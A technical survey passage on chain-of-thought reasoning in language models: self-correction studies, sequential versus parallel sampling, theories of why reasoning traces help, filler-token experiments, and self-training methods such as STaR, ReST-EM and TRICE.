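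The changes in accuracy are too small to interpret. He et al. tested 50 questions on AQuA and 100 on each of the other datasets, so the gain on SVAMP is two questions and the loss on AQuA is one. Choosing examples that share words with the new question worked no better than choosing them at random. Some stored traces may also reach a correct answer through invalid reasoning, which the filter cannot detect.

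### Self-correction without feedback

In an early and influential study, Huang and colleagues had models answer a question, look for problems in the answer and then answer again. They did not tell the models whether the first answer was right.

| Model and dataset | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
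| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| Llama-2-70B, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Earlier papers had reported large gains from the same kind of review. Huang and colleagues found that the experimenters in some of those studies had used the correct answers to decide when to stop the review. With this help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%.

Most of that rise requires no skill at self-correction. Each CommonsenseQA question has five options, so a program that keeps every correct answer and replaces each wrong one with a random untried option would raise accuracy from 75.8% to about 88% in two rounds of replacement.

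A weak first prompt caused another misleading result. The task was to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the original prompt did not clearly say that the text had to include all of them. When Huang and colleagues reran the task with that prompt, self-correction raised the share of concepts included from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they stated the requirement in the first prompt, the first attempt included 81.8% of the concepts, and self-correction lowered the share to 75.1%.

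These results come from older models, and newer models revise better. But the same three questions still apply to any claim that extra rounds help: who decides when to stop, how good the first prompt was, and what the same number of independent samples would have achieved.

### When another round pays

An average accuracy can hide many changes in both directions. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted them separately for 29 open models. Let A be the accuracy of the first answers, R the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and H the share of correct answers that it breaks. The change in accuracy is

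Δ = (1 − A) × R − A × H.

Revision therefore helps only if A is below R / (R + H). On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and made 5.4% of its correct ones wrong. At those rates, the break-even accuracy is 87%. The model started at 89% and lost 1.1 points. On a task where it started at 70%, the same rates would have raised its accuracy by nearly 7 points.

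Revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal inference. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) likewise argues that the effect may depend on the kind of task.

Some gains were large. Llama-3.1-8B went from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, even though it changed 19% of its correct answers to wrong ones. Its starting score was about the same as PaLM 540B's in 2022 without any reasoning steps, so the second round may have given the model its first chance to work through the problem. The gain for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model is more convincing, because it started at about 80% on the same dataset, then corrected 130 answers and made 44 correct ones wrong.

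Zhang also trained small classifiers to predict from the first response whether to revise it, a decision Wu and colleagues make with an entropy threshold. With Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. With Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but using the classifier eliminated the entire gain. Zhang points out that being unsure of an answer is different from being likely to improve it, since a model may be unsure and still get the question wrong the second time.

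The wording of the request also affects accuracy. Zhang compared five revision prompts on BoolQ across 11 models. All five lowered average accuracy, though the neutral one lowered it the least. Stronger instructions to switch answers made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct.

The break-even formula also helps explain why a second review can undo some of the gains of the first. *SciΠvot* (2026), a test of scientific judgement, had five recent models review their answers twice. The first review corrected 422 errors and introduced 302, which raised average accuracy from 39.2% to 44.0%. The second corrected 264 and introduced 305, and accuracy fell to 42.3%.

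These figures imply roughly 2,500 answers. In the first review, the models corrected about 28% of wrong answers and made about 31% of correct ones wrong. At those rates, corrections and new errors would cancel out at 47% accuracy, and the models started below that. In the second review, the rates were about 19% and 28%, which put the break-even point at about 40%, a level the models had already passed. The models could also read more of the project files during each review, so some of the early gain may have come from new information.

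In the same study, longer reasoning within a single answer had mixed results. Raising the requested effort from low to maximum improved the scores of four of the five models but lowered Sol's from 36.1% to 29.2%.

*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) reports a milder version of the same pattern for a method that redirects suspect traces. Across six benchmarks, the first correction accounted for most of the improvement. When the method always accepted the new attempt, Qwen3-4B kept improving for three rounds, while Qwen3-8B peaked in the second and declined slightly in the third.

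### Rounds against independent samples

A user who wants eight attempts at a problem can run them one after another, each with earlier attempts in the prompt, or run them independently and take a vote. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on models trained to write long traces, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-14B. For the same number of attempts, independent ones did better on both competition mathematics and programming. In the mathematics tests, asking the model to answer again worked better than asking it to find problems in its previous response.

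Gu and colleagues tested three explanations:

- Voting might be what gives independent samples their advantage. But applying the same vote to the answers from successive rounds did not close the gap.
- Long prompts might confuse the model. But adding up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code did not lower the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash on programming problems.
- Earlier solutions might stop the model from exploring. The evidence supports this one. With several solutions already in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote much shorter traces, and its new programs resembled one another more closely than independent ones did.

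In one example from Gu and colleagues, Qwen3-14B answers 147 to a counting problem whose correct answer is 735. Its next solution repeats nearly the same text and the same wrong number. They also found attention patterns typical of copying, whether the earlier solutions were right or wrong.

Uncertainty can appear to fall over successive rounds because the model copies its earlier answers. In that case, agreement between the answers is weak evidence that they are correct. Agreement among independent samples is better evidence.

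In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about accuracy. With the same token budget, revising an answer in successive rounds beat voting over independent traces in 43 of 45 comparisons across five open models. The largest gap was on the 30 problems of the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, where Qwen3-235B solved 23 with six rounds of revision and 9 with a vote over six traces.

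The length limit may explain much of this. Sharma and Chopra capped each trace at 4,096 tokens, while Gu and colleagues allowed Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models a context of 32,000 tokens. A hard contest problem can take more than 4,096 tokens, so many independent traces may have ended before reaching an answer. A later round could continue the unfinished work, and Sharma and Chopra's prompt for later rounds begins "Wait, continue your analysis". On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the advantage was about four points or less for three of the five models.

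If this explanation is right, the two studies are compatible, because another round helps a model finish an incomplete solution but helps much less when the model has already finished. Gu and colleagues' comparison has its own bias because it counts solutions rather than tokens. Their models wrote less in later rounds, so the sequential runs probably used fewer tokens, and a comparison with equal token use might be closer.

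Sharma and Chopra also tried giving more weight to traces in which the model was more confident about each token. For independent traces, this weighting beat a plain vote in all six comparisons, by up to 3.4 points, but the gain in each of the four AIME comparisons was a single problem.

### What outside feedback adds

Outside feedback explains many of the cases where later rounds help, but Zhang's gains occurred without it. Such feedback can keep the model from changing correct answers and show it which attempts failed.

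*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects using 709 four-option questions about mathematical reasoning. Without feedback, revision did not significantly improve the accuracy of any of the five models tested, including DeepSeek-R1. Human annotators given the same instructions improved their accuracy from 83% to 88%. The models had some ability to detect errors, since they revised wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as correct ones, but the replacements were often wrong too. Tests with GPT-5 models showed the same general pattern.

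Tao and colleagues then told each model whether its first answer was right, without revealing the correct option. Accuracy was 1.1 to 7.4 points higher than with unaided revision. The models kept at least 97% of their correct answers, which accounts for much of the gain.

The models were less good at correcting wrong answers. After feedback that an answer is wrong, three options remain, so a random guess would be right a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41% of its wrong answers and Llama-3.1-405B corrected 17%. GPT-4o corrected 33%, about the same as random guessing.

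Several of Zhang's models improved substantially through revision with no new information. Tao and colleagues' conclusion that revision cannot reduce uncertainty about the correct answer without external information is therefore too strong as a general rule. It fits better when the model has already done most of what it can in the first round.

In programming, feedback can carry more than one bit, since a failed test can show which input caused the problem and what went wrong. Gu and colleagues gave models the errors from a few public tests after each attempt, but revising in rounds still did worse than independent sampling. Some programs passed those tests but failed hidden ones, and some models got stuck on the same error. When the feedback also covered the hidden tests, revision caught up for Gemini 2.5 Flash and a DeepSeek model with 14 billion weights, but not for one with 7 billion.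 A user would not normally have such complete feedback.

*ReAPO* (2026) found that retrying can help when a verifier, a procedure that checks answers independently of the model, gives feedback on the first attempt. The experiment used Qwen3-1.7B-Base on AIME 2025 and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. Pairs of attempts, with the verifier's feedback in between, matched the success rate of 2,048 independent attempts with about 1.7 times fewer responses. With only a few attempts, independent sampling did slightly better.

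## What does a reasoning trace change when the model's weights stay fixed?

Wu and colleagues' results with GPT-3.5 show that most of the benefit of CoT prompting comes from a single trace. It is not obvious why a trace should help, since it adds no new data and doesn't change the weights.

Researchers have offered three main explanations. Writing out steps may let a transformer calculate for longer, help it connect facts it learned separately, or act like a small change to the weights. The third sounds most like self-training, but it explains the least because its mathematics applies equally when the steps are nonsense.

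### A longer calculation

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer works from the results of the one below. A model with 60 layers can do many computations in parallel, but it can carry out only about 60 steps that depend on one another before it produces the next token. A reasoning trace allows a longer chain of steps, because each intermediate result the model writes goes back in at the first layer, and the next 60 steps can start from it.

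Suppose a model has to track the parity of a string of bits, which is 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even.

| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running parity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each entry in the second row depends only on the entry before it and one new bit. A model that writes out this row does one easy step per token, while a model that answers immediately has to work out the final parity in a single pass.

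Parity is a bit too easy to show the difference a reasoning trace makes. The order of the bits doesn't matter, so a network can count all the 1s at once and check whether the total is odd. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* and found that one layer was enough.

Shuffling five objects is harder. Start with A B C D E, swap the first two, then move the last to the front. The result is E B A C D. Making the same moves in the opposite order gives A E B C D. Because order matters, counting the moves isn't enough to find the result. Complexity theorists widely believe that no fixed number of parallel layers can handle arbitrarily long lists of shuffles. In Li, Liu and colleagues' experiments, transformers without CoT needed many layers for tasks like this or failed altogether. With CoT, they succeeded at any depth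 above a small minimum.

Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that CoT lets transformers solve a particular arithmetic problem that they probably can't solve without it. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows more generally how the range of solvable problems grows with the number of written steps.

| Steps for an input of length n | Problems a transformer can solve |
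|---|---|
| None | Only highly parallel ones (a class called TC⁰) |
| About log n | At most those solvable with a logarithmic amount of memory |
| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can do, including the shuffles |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

A short trace may add very little. Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify any concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help.

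The claim that transformers need the extra steps rests on unproven conjectures in complexity theory. The constructions also use an idealised form of attention (the part of a transformer that gathers information from other tokens), a slightly altered normalisation, and numbers whose precision grows with the length of the computation. Li, Liu and colleagues assume fixed precision instead. Without written steps, their transformers cannot compute even parity once the input is long enough, but with T steps they can compute anything that a logic circuit with T gates can. Both papers show that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them or that any current language model has them.

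Serial computation competes with self-training as an explanation of CoT. Retraining a classifier changes its weights but not the number of layers each image passes through. Serial computation also doesn't depend on uncertainty, since a model tracking the shuffles could predict every step with certainty. Errors spread differently too, because one wrong entry in the running parity flips all the later ones until a second mistake flips them back, whereas wrong pseudo-labels tend to produce more wrong labels of the same kind.

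### Connecting facts learned separately

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, ask what a model needs to answer "What is the climate of France's capital?" An encyclopedia page about France names Paris as the capital, and a page about Paris describes its climate, but the page about France probably doesn't mention the climate of Paris. A model trained on these pages has learned both facts without seeing the question and its answer together. Writing "the capital of France is Paris" lets the model use the first fact and then the second.

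In terms of probabilities, if A affects C only through B, then

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A),

where the sum runs over the possible values of B. Suppose that B is true 90% of the time when A is, and that C is true 80% of the time with B and 10% without it (these numbers are invented). Going through B gives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. If C is true 45% of the time overall, a model that has never seen A and C together will tend to answer 0.45, ignoring A.

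To test this, Prystawski and colleagues built networks of 100 yes-or-no variables that influenced one another and trained small transformers on samples from them. Each sample showed only a neighbourhood of closely connected variables, and 25 strongly related pairs never appeared in the same sample. The researchers then gave each transformer the value of one variable from such a pair and had it estimate the probability of the other.

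Estimates were clearly more accurate when the model first generated values for variables in between. It did about as well choosing those variables itself as when the experimenters supplied the ideal ones, while irrelevant variables did not help. The advantage depended on how they had arranged the training data:

- When each sample contained nearly all the variables, intermediate steps made little difference.
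- When the neighbourhoods came from a different network, variables that appeared together had little influence on one another, so the model had no reliable links to follow.
- For pairs that did appear together in the local samples, the direct answer was already almost perfect.

The gain also required averaging over several traces. Each trace includes only one value for each intermediate variable, so an estimate from a single trace was noisy. Prystawski and colleagues averaged over ten traces and note that this resembles majority voting.

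This explanation is closer to self-training. Both methods extract more from information already available, and both need data with the right structure, which was well-separated classes for Grandvalet and Bengio and is overlapping neighbourhoods here. Uncertainty also falls in the numerical example, from 0.99 to 0.84 bits as the probability rises from 0.45 to 0.73, but only as a by-product of using the learned links. If the direct guess had been an overconfident 0.95, the same calculation would have corrected it to 0.73 and raised the entropy.

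The links a model learned in training help explain how it can correct itself on a single question. They guide the correction in place of other unlabelled points.

### Context as a change to the weights

Developers usually train weights by gradient descent, which means measuring the error, changing the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeating. A transformer can also carry out this procedure in its written steps, as Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, prove for one simple task. The prompt contains n pairs (x, y) that follow a hidden rule y = w · x, and the model has to find w. Each step it writes is a new estimate:

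wᵢ = wᵢ₋₁ − (η/n) Σ x (wᵢ₋₁ · x − y),

where the sum runs over the pairs and η sets the size of the step. With the pairs (1, 3) and (−1, −3), the rule is y = 3x. Starting at 0 with η = 0.5, the estimates are 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625, and the error halves each time.

Huang, Wang and Lee's network has one layer and a simplified form of attention. If it answers immediately, it can do no better than one step of gradient descent, which leaves a large error when the vector w has many dimensions and the examples are limited. With written steps it recovers w almost exactly, and the steps needed grow only with the logarithm of the number of dimensions. Huang, Wang and Lee also prove that training can find the right network weights from a special starting point, using correct intermediate estimates that they compute in advance.

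After training, the network works from its own estimates, and its errors stay small because every step uses the labelled pairs in the prompt. If it wrote 2 instead of 1.5 in the example, the next estimate would be 2.5, which is still closer to 3. The proof relies on these labels, which an ordinary question doesn't include, so it connects CoT with supervised training. Liu and Yang's transformer is a better match for self-training because it learns from unlabelled points in its prompt.

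Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove something much more general. In each transformer layer, the output of attention goes into a small network that begins by multiplying it by a weight matrix W. Let a be attention's output for the current token without the context, and a′ its output with the context. Adding the context then has exactly the same effect as leaving it out and changing W by

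ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

In one dimension, take W = 4, a = 2 and a′ = 3. The context raises the product from 4 × 2 = 8 to 4 × 3 = 12. The formula gives ΔW = 4 × 1 × 2 / 4 = 2, and (4 + 2) × 2 is also 12. In higher dimensions, ΔW is a matrix of rank one, so it affects only the part of an input that lies along a. It is the smallest change to W that reproduces the effect.

The equivalence between context and a weight update holds for any context and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network. Dherin and colleagues also write the changes from successive tokens as steps of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that this form is a matter of algebra, since any sequence of changes can be written that way with a suitable loss. A correct trace, a wrong trace and a row of dots all count as weight updates in this sense, so the equivalence cannot explain why good reasoning improves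 answers.

The weight change ΔW also depends on the token the model is processing, so it differs from one token to the next, whereas a retrained classifier uses the same weights for every input. However, in a one-layer model trained on linear regression, Dherin and colleagues fitted a fixed change to as many as 100 inputs and found that it approximated the context's effect on new ones.

Their most informative experiment compares these implied changes with real fine-tuning on the same labelled examples. The two kinds of change pointed in similar directions and reduced the error in similar ways. This is decent evidence that transformers can learn from examples in a prompt, at least for linear regression, but again the examples had labels. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the equivalence to every position in the text,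 later layers and more realistic layers with normalisation. The paper's tests also use simple linear regression.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) apply the idea directly to reasoning traces in *Deciphering Trajectory-Aided LLM Reasoning*. They treat each token of a trace as a "pseudo-gradient" step that moves the model towards the answer. Their proposition states that, for a one-layer transformer without normalisation, some change to the weights reproduces the effect of adding a token. The proof is only approximate in general because it rewrites the new token as a combination of earlier ones. The proposition requires little, since adding the change in output to the layer's final bias term would reproduce the effect exactly. It does not establish that the weight change reduces any loss.

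Wu and colleagues claim that a model's uncertainty falls during a reasoning trace. They rely on experiments with QwQ-32B, a model trained to write long traces. They interrupted its traces on problems from the AIME 2024 contest at many points and measured the probability it assigned to the answer. In the four examples they plot, this probability rose during the trace, with sharp changes around words such as "Wait". These results fit the claim, but the probability would also rise if the model were doing a long calculation or connecting separate facts.

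Another of their experiments fits badly with the idea that each token is an optimisation step. A second model summarised traces by Qwen3-32B, leaving out the final answers. Qwen3-32B performed about as well with these much shorter summaries as with its own full reasoning, especially when it had 16 attempts. The results recorded in a trace seem to matter more than the number of tokens, though Qwen3-32B still had to produce the long trace first.

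### Dots in place of reasoning

Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, helps separate these explanations. The model still gets extra positions for computation, but a dot does not carry an intermediate result back to the first layer. Filler therefore allows more parallel work but not a longer chain of dependent steps.

When Wei and colleagues had LaMDA write dots instead of reasoning steps in 2022, the dots gave no benefit. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, report that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did not benefit either, but they trained a small transformer that did. It had to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero when each digit position is summed separately, modulo 10. For example, 75, 22 and 13 qualify because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both end in zero. The model reached 100% accuracy with dots, but its accuracy was low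 without them.

The dots work here because the task splits into many independent sums, and different positions can handle different pairs. Training was still difficult, and the model learned to use the dots only when its training data also included written solutions that split the task this way. Solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones did not teach the model to use the dots.

Newer models can use filler without such training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt had Claude Opus 4.5 answer fairly easy competition problems without reasoning. Adding filler such as "1 2 3" before the answer raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025), filler raised accuracy on multiple-choice exams by up to 12.4 points. The gains were mostly in smaller models, and long runs of padding tokens made most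 models much less accurate.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) gives the clearest account of what happens, testing two large open models on several tasks, including short systems of equations. In a shortened example, the model is given ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21 and asked for 3da − 79. Since da = 81, the answer is 164. On these equation problems, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Dots, numbers and letters worked about equally well, but scrambled sequences helped less, and filler placed before the question did not help.

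Brauer and colleagues decoded the network's intermediate values. With dots, the values appeared at the filler positions and formed from layer to layer in the same order as when the model answered immediately. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. Filler computation thus looks like one ordinary pass spread over more positions. This computation does affect the answer. When the researchers copied the internal record of the dots from one question to a similar one, the answer changed in 35% of cases, and in 6% the model gave the answer to the question the record came from.

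So in current models, part of the gain from a trace may come from having more positions, regardless of the text's content. This counts against the comparison with self-training, which depends on the content of the output. In one test, a newer model, Kimi K2.5, wrote the filler itself. On the attempts where it complied, writing 25 dots raised its accuracy on the equations from 29% to 39%. The model was feeding its output back to itself, but the dots contained no answer or reasoning to learn from.

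### Wrong reasoning in the examples

Another test lets the model reason freely but puts mistakes in the solved examples in its prompt. Li, Liu and colleagues cite two 2022 papers in which CoT prompting still helped when the examples contained incorrect steps. If the examples worked mainly as training data, the incorrect steps should have taught the model a wrong method. The examples more likely prompt the model to write out steps, which Kojima and colleagues achieved with one sentence and no examples.

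Cheng and colleagues' tests with failed solutions showed that mistakes in the model's own trace have a different effect from mistakes in the prompt's examples. If the model gets an intermediate result wrong in a question about apples, it can use that result in the next step, whereas a mistake in an example about tennis balls has no bearing on the question.

### Which tasks benefit

If traces work mainly by allowing longer calculations, they should help most on tasks that require calculation. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) checked this in *To CoT or not to CoT?* by collecting 1,218 comparisons between CoT and direct answers from 110 papers and running their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets.

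"To CoT or not to CoT?" compares published results with and without chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting. CoT added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with CoT and 56.1 without. The paper's own experiments showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output.

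They also separated planning a solution, such as turning a word problem into equations, from carrying it out. CoT helped mainly with carrying out the plan, and an external solver did that even better. This is good evidence for the serial explanation, since a solver contributes only calculation.

Falling uncertainty explains these results less well. Models are often unsure about commonsense questions, so feeding a trace back should help there too, but the gains are small. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the model lacking the necessary facts, which is plausible. If so, the benefit depends on what the model can retrieve or calculate, and uncertainty alone predicts it poorly.

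The evidence on connecting separate facts is mixed. CoT gave no overall gain on MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that require several linked facts. Models may be able to connect a few facts without writing out the steps. DeepSeek V3, without any filler or written steps, was right 61% of the time on questions such as "What is the last letter of the capital of this Indian state?"

Sprague and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier, and the pattern they found may be weaker now. Longer reasoning helped most of the recent models on *SciΠvot*'s questions of scientific judgement. Developers now train models specifically to write useful traces, so reasoning may also help on tasks where asking a model to think step by step once made very little difference.

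## How are a model's reasoning traces turned into training data?

A developer can fine-tune a model on its own reasoning traces, which makes CoT prompting one step in a real self-training loop. The model answers many questions, a filter keeps some of the traces, and training makes similar traces more probable. The methods differ mainly in their filters. Early methods kept traces whose final answer matched an answer key, while others kept those that reached the model's most common answer. In some of the newest methods, the model also writes the questions.

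### Learning from traces that reach the right answer

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", introduced the basic loop. The method needs a large set of questions with correct answers, but only a handful of written-out solutions, which go in the prompt as examples.

1. Have the model answer every question with CoT, using greedy decoding.
2. Keep each trace whose final answer matches the answer key.
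3. For each question the model got wrong, add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and have the model write a new trace. If this trace ends in the correct answer, keep it but delete the hint, as if the model had solved the question unaided.
4. Fine-tune the original model on all the traces kept in this round.
5. Go back to step 1 with the new model, and stop when accuracy levels off.

This invented round has four questions. The apples and penguins questions come from Wei and colleagues. In the restaurant question, a family orders a $10 appetizer and four $20 main courses and tips 20%, so the bill is $90 × 1.2 = $108. In the last question, the model has to find the speed of a train that covers 180 km in 2.5 hours.

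| Question | Correct answer | First attempt | Attempt with hint | Added to the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | 9 | 9 | – | First trace |
| Restaurant | 108 | 96 (leaves out the appetizer) | 108 | Second trace, minus the hint |
| Train | 72 | 90 | 75 | Nothing |
| Penguins | 12 | 12 (by faulty reasoning) | – | First trace, fault included |

The filter compares only final answers, so it keeps the faulty penguin trace. The traces are the pseudo-labels in this method, because people supplied the answers and the model supplied only the steps.

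Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights that is very weak by current standards. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Training of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None, CoT prompt only | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuned on answers without traces | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR nearly matched the 73.0% accuracy of a GPT-3 model about 30 times larger that was fine-tuned on answers alone. On adding numbers of up to five digits, STaR reached 89.5% after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for training without traces.

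Hints supplied traces for 8.5% of the CommonsenseQA training questions but only 0.5% of those in GSM8K. Even when given the answer, GPT-J could rarely produce arithmetic that reached it. Arguing for a known option on a multiple-choice question is much easier, and some of the traces merely asserted that the chosen option fitted the question.

The loop also needs a model that can already answer some questions correctly. It could not get started with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, even on arithmetic. Similarly, Frei and colleagues' theorem about classifiers holds only if the initial error rate is low enough.

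### The trace as a hidden variable

Sampling, filtering and fine-tuning together approximate a standard statistical procedure. In *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) treat the reasoning trace as a hidden (or "latent") variable, because the dataset contains questions and answers but no reasoning. Many different traces could lead to the same answer.

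Let x be a question, y its correct answer and z a trace. The model writes z with probability p(z | x). Let c(z, y) be 1 if the trace ends in y and 0 if it does not. The probability that the model answers correctly is then

P(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) c(z, y),

where the sum runs over all possible traces. Majority voting estimates the same kind of sum, because an answer's share of the samples approximates the total probability of the traces that lead to it.

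The aim of training is to maximise the average of log P(y | x) over the questions. Nobody can list all the traces, so it helps to work with a lower bound. For any distribution q over traces that end in the correct answer,

log P(y | x) ≥ Σ q(z) log [p(z | x) / q(z)].

Expectation-maximization, the procedure that Liu and Yang's transformer followed to locate clusters, raises this bound in two alternating steps:

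- **Expectation.** Keep the weights fixed and choose the best q. This is q(z) = p(z | x) c(z, y) / P(y | x), the model's own distribution restricted to correct traces. Sampling traces and discarding the wrong ones draws from exactly this distribution.
- **Maximization.** Keep q fixed and change the weights to raise Σ q(z) log p(z | x). This is ordinary fine-tuning on the traces that survived.

After an exact expectation step, the two sides of the inequality are equal. The maximization step can only raise the right-hand side, so the probability of a correct answer cannot fall.

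Suppose the model has three possible traces for the apples question. Two end in 9, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1, and the third ends in 27, with probability 0.7. P(y | x) is therefore 0.3, and the best q gives the two correct traces weights of 2/3 and 1/3. If the model were flexible enough to match q exactly, one round would raise its accuracy on this question from 30% to 100%. The more probable correct trace would still be twice as probable as the other, because the filter treats both equally.

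A large model could do this for every training question by memorising the traces, which would not help with new questions. The derivation guarantees progress only on the training set.

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) built a method called ReST-EM on these two steps. It samples 32 solutions to each mathematics problem, or 64 to each programming problem, and checks them against the known answer or unit tests. It uses no hints, because hints in early trials led to many solutions with correct answers but incorrect reasoning. It differs from ordinary reinforcement learning mainly in collecting a whole batch of samples from a fixed model before changing the weights, which takes less computation for large models.

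The accuracy of PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, rose by 6.3 points on MATH, a set of competition math problems, and by 6.4 points on introductory programming problems from the APPS dataset. MATH accuracy was 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many samples gave 40.3%, so letting the improved model write the next batch helped somewhat.

On APPS, however, a second round lowered test accuracy, even though accuracy on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, because APPS had only 2,342 training problems compared with 7,500 for MATH.

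They also found that, on about 5,000 MATH questions with one solution each, training on the model's own solutions gave better results than training on human-written ones. Their explanation is that the model's solutions are closer to what it would write anyway. This fits the derivation, where q contains only traces that the model already produces with some probability.

### Where the approximation is biased

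In the exact procedure, every question counts equally. If a developer simply pools all the correct traces, easy questions count for more. With 32 samples each, a question that the model solves 90% of the time contributes about 29 traces, while one that it solves 5% of the time contributes one or two. Training on this pool follows the slope of P instead of log P, and the two are related by

∇P = P × ∇log P.

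The factor P shrinks the influence of questions the model usually gets wrong. Singh and colleagues reduce this imbalance by keeping at most 10 solutions per question.

Phan and colleagues find the same bias in STaR, which neglects the questions that the model finds hard. Greedy decoding makes this bias worse. After many training steps on one set of traces, the model has nearly memorised them, so it produces the same traces in the next round and solves few new questions.

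Hints introduce a different bias, because the traces a model writes when it knows the answer are not a fair sample of the correct traces it would write without help. In one experiment, Phan and colleagues trained a helper to write traces with the answer in view. The helper's reasoning stayed close to what the model wrote without the answer, including the mistakes, but still ended with the correct answer. By their measure of divergence, the helper differed from the unaided model by about 0.6 units in the reasoning and 42.5 in the final answer.

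TRICE stores one trace for each question, which the model initially writes with a hint. Each time a question comes up, the model writes a new trace without the hint. If the new trace is correct, it replaces the stored one. If it is wrong, training uses the stored trace, as long as that one is correct. A question that the model solves 5% of the time gets a new stored trace only about once in 20 attempts, but once it has a correct one, it contributes to training every time it comes up. Questions that have never produced a correct trace contribute nothing.

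TRICE also learns from wrong traces. Let β be the model's current success rate, estimated from other questions in the same batch. A new correct trace gets a weight of 1 − β. When the new trace is wrong, the stored correct trace gets a weight of 1 and the wrong one gets −β, so training makes it less probable. At a success rate of 90%, a new correct trace gets a weight of 0.1, while a wrong one gets −0.9. These weights leave the average direction of the training updates unchanged but make the updates less noisy as the model improves.

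Phan and colleagues tested the method on PaLM 2-M. They trained a set of vectors placed before the prompt and kept the model's weights fixed. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of 27 varied reasoning tasks. The table shows accuracy in per cent with greedy decoding.

| Method | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.0 | 53.5 |
| Four samples per question, keeping the correct ones | 64.6 | 77.9 |
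| TRICE | 72.8 | 74.7 |

TRICE found a correct trace for 98.8% of the GSM8K training questions, compared with 80.2% for STaR. But plain sampling and filtering did slightly better than TRICE on GSM8K, despite the paper's general claim that TRICE outperforms it. Even a version of TRICE that started from human-written examples reached only 77.7%. Correcting the bias seems to matter more on BIG-Bench Hard, where most tasks have only 150 training questions and losing the difficult ones does more harm.

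The studies also report different results with random sampling. Zelikman and colleagues found that it made GPT-J worse, because more of its correct answers came from bad reasoning. Phan and colleagues had little trouble sampling at a high temperature, and suggest that their stronger model wrote better traces from the start.

### Replacing the answer key with a vote

Wang and colleagues had suggested in their paper on majority voting that the method could also produce training data. Later in 2022, Huang, Gu and colleagues tried this with PaLM 540B in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*. (This is a different Huang from the one who wrote the self-correction study.) Without using an answer key, they sampled 32 traces for each question, took the most frequent answer and fine-tuned the model on every trace that reached it.

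In the restaurant example, three sampled traces end in 108, 96 and 108, so the method keeps the two that end in 108. If two of the three had left out the appetizer, it would have kept those two instead.

In the derivation, the majority answer replaces y, so training raises the probability of that answer whether or not it is correct. This is much closer to self-training with a classifier, because both the answers and the traces are pseudo-labels.

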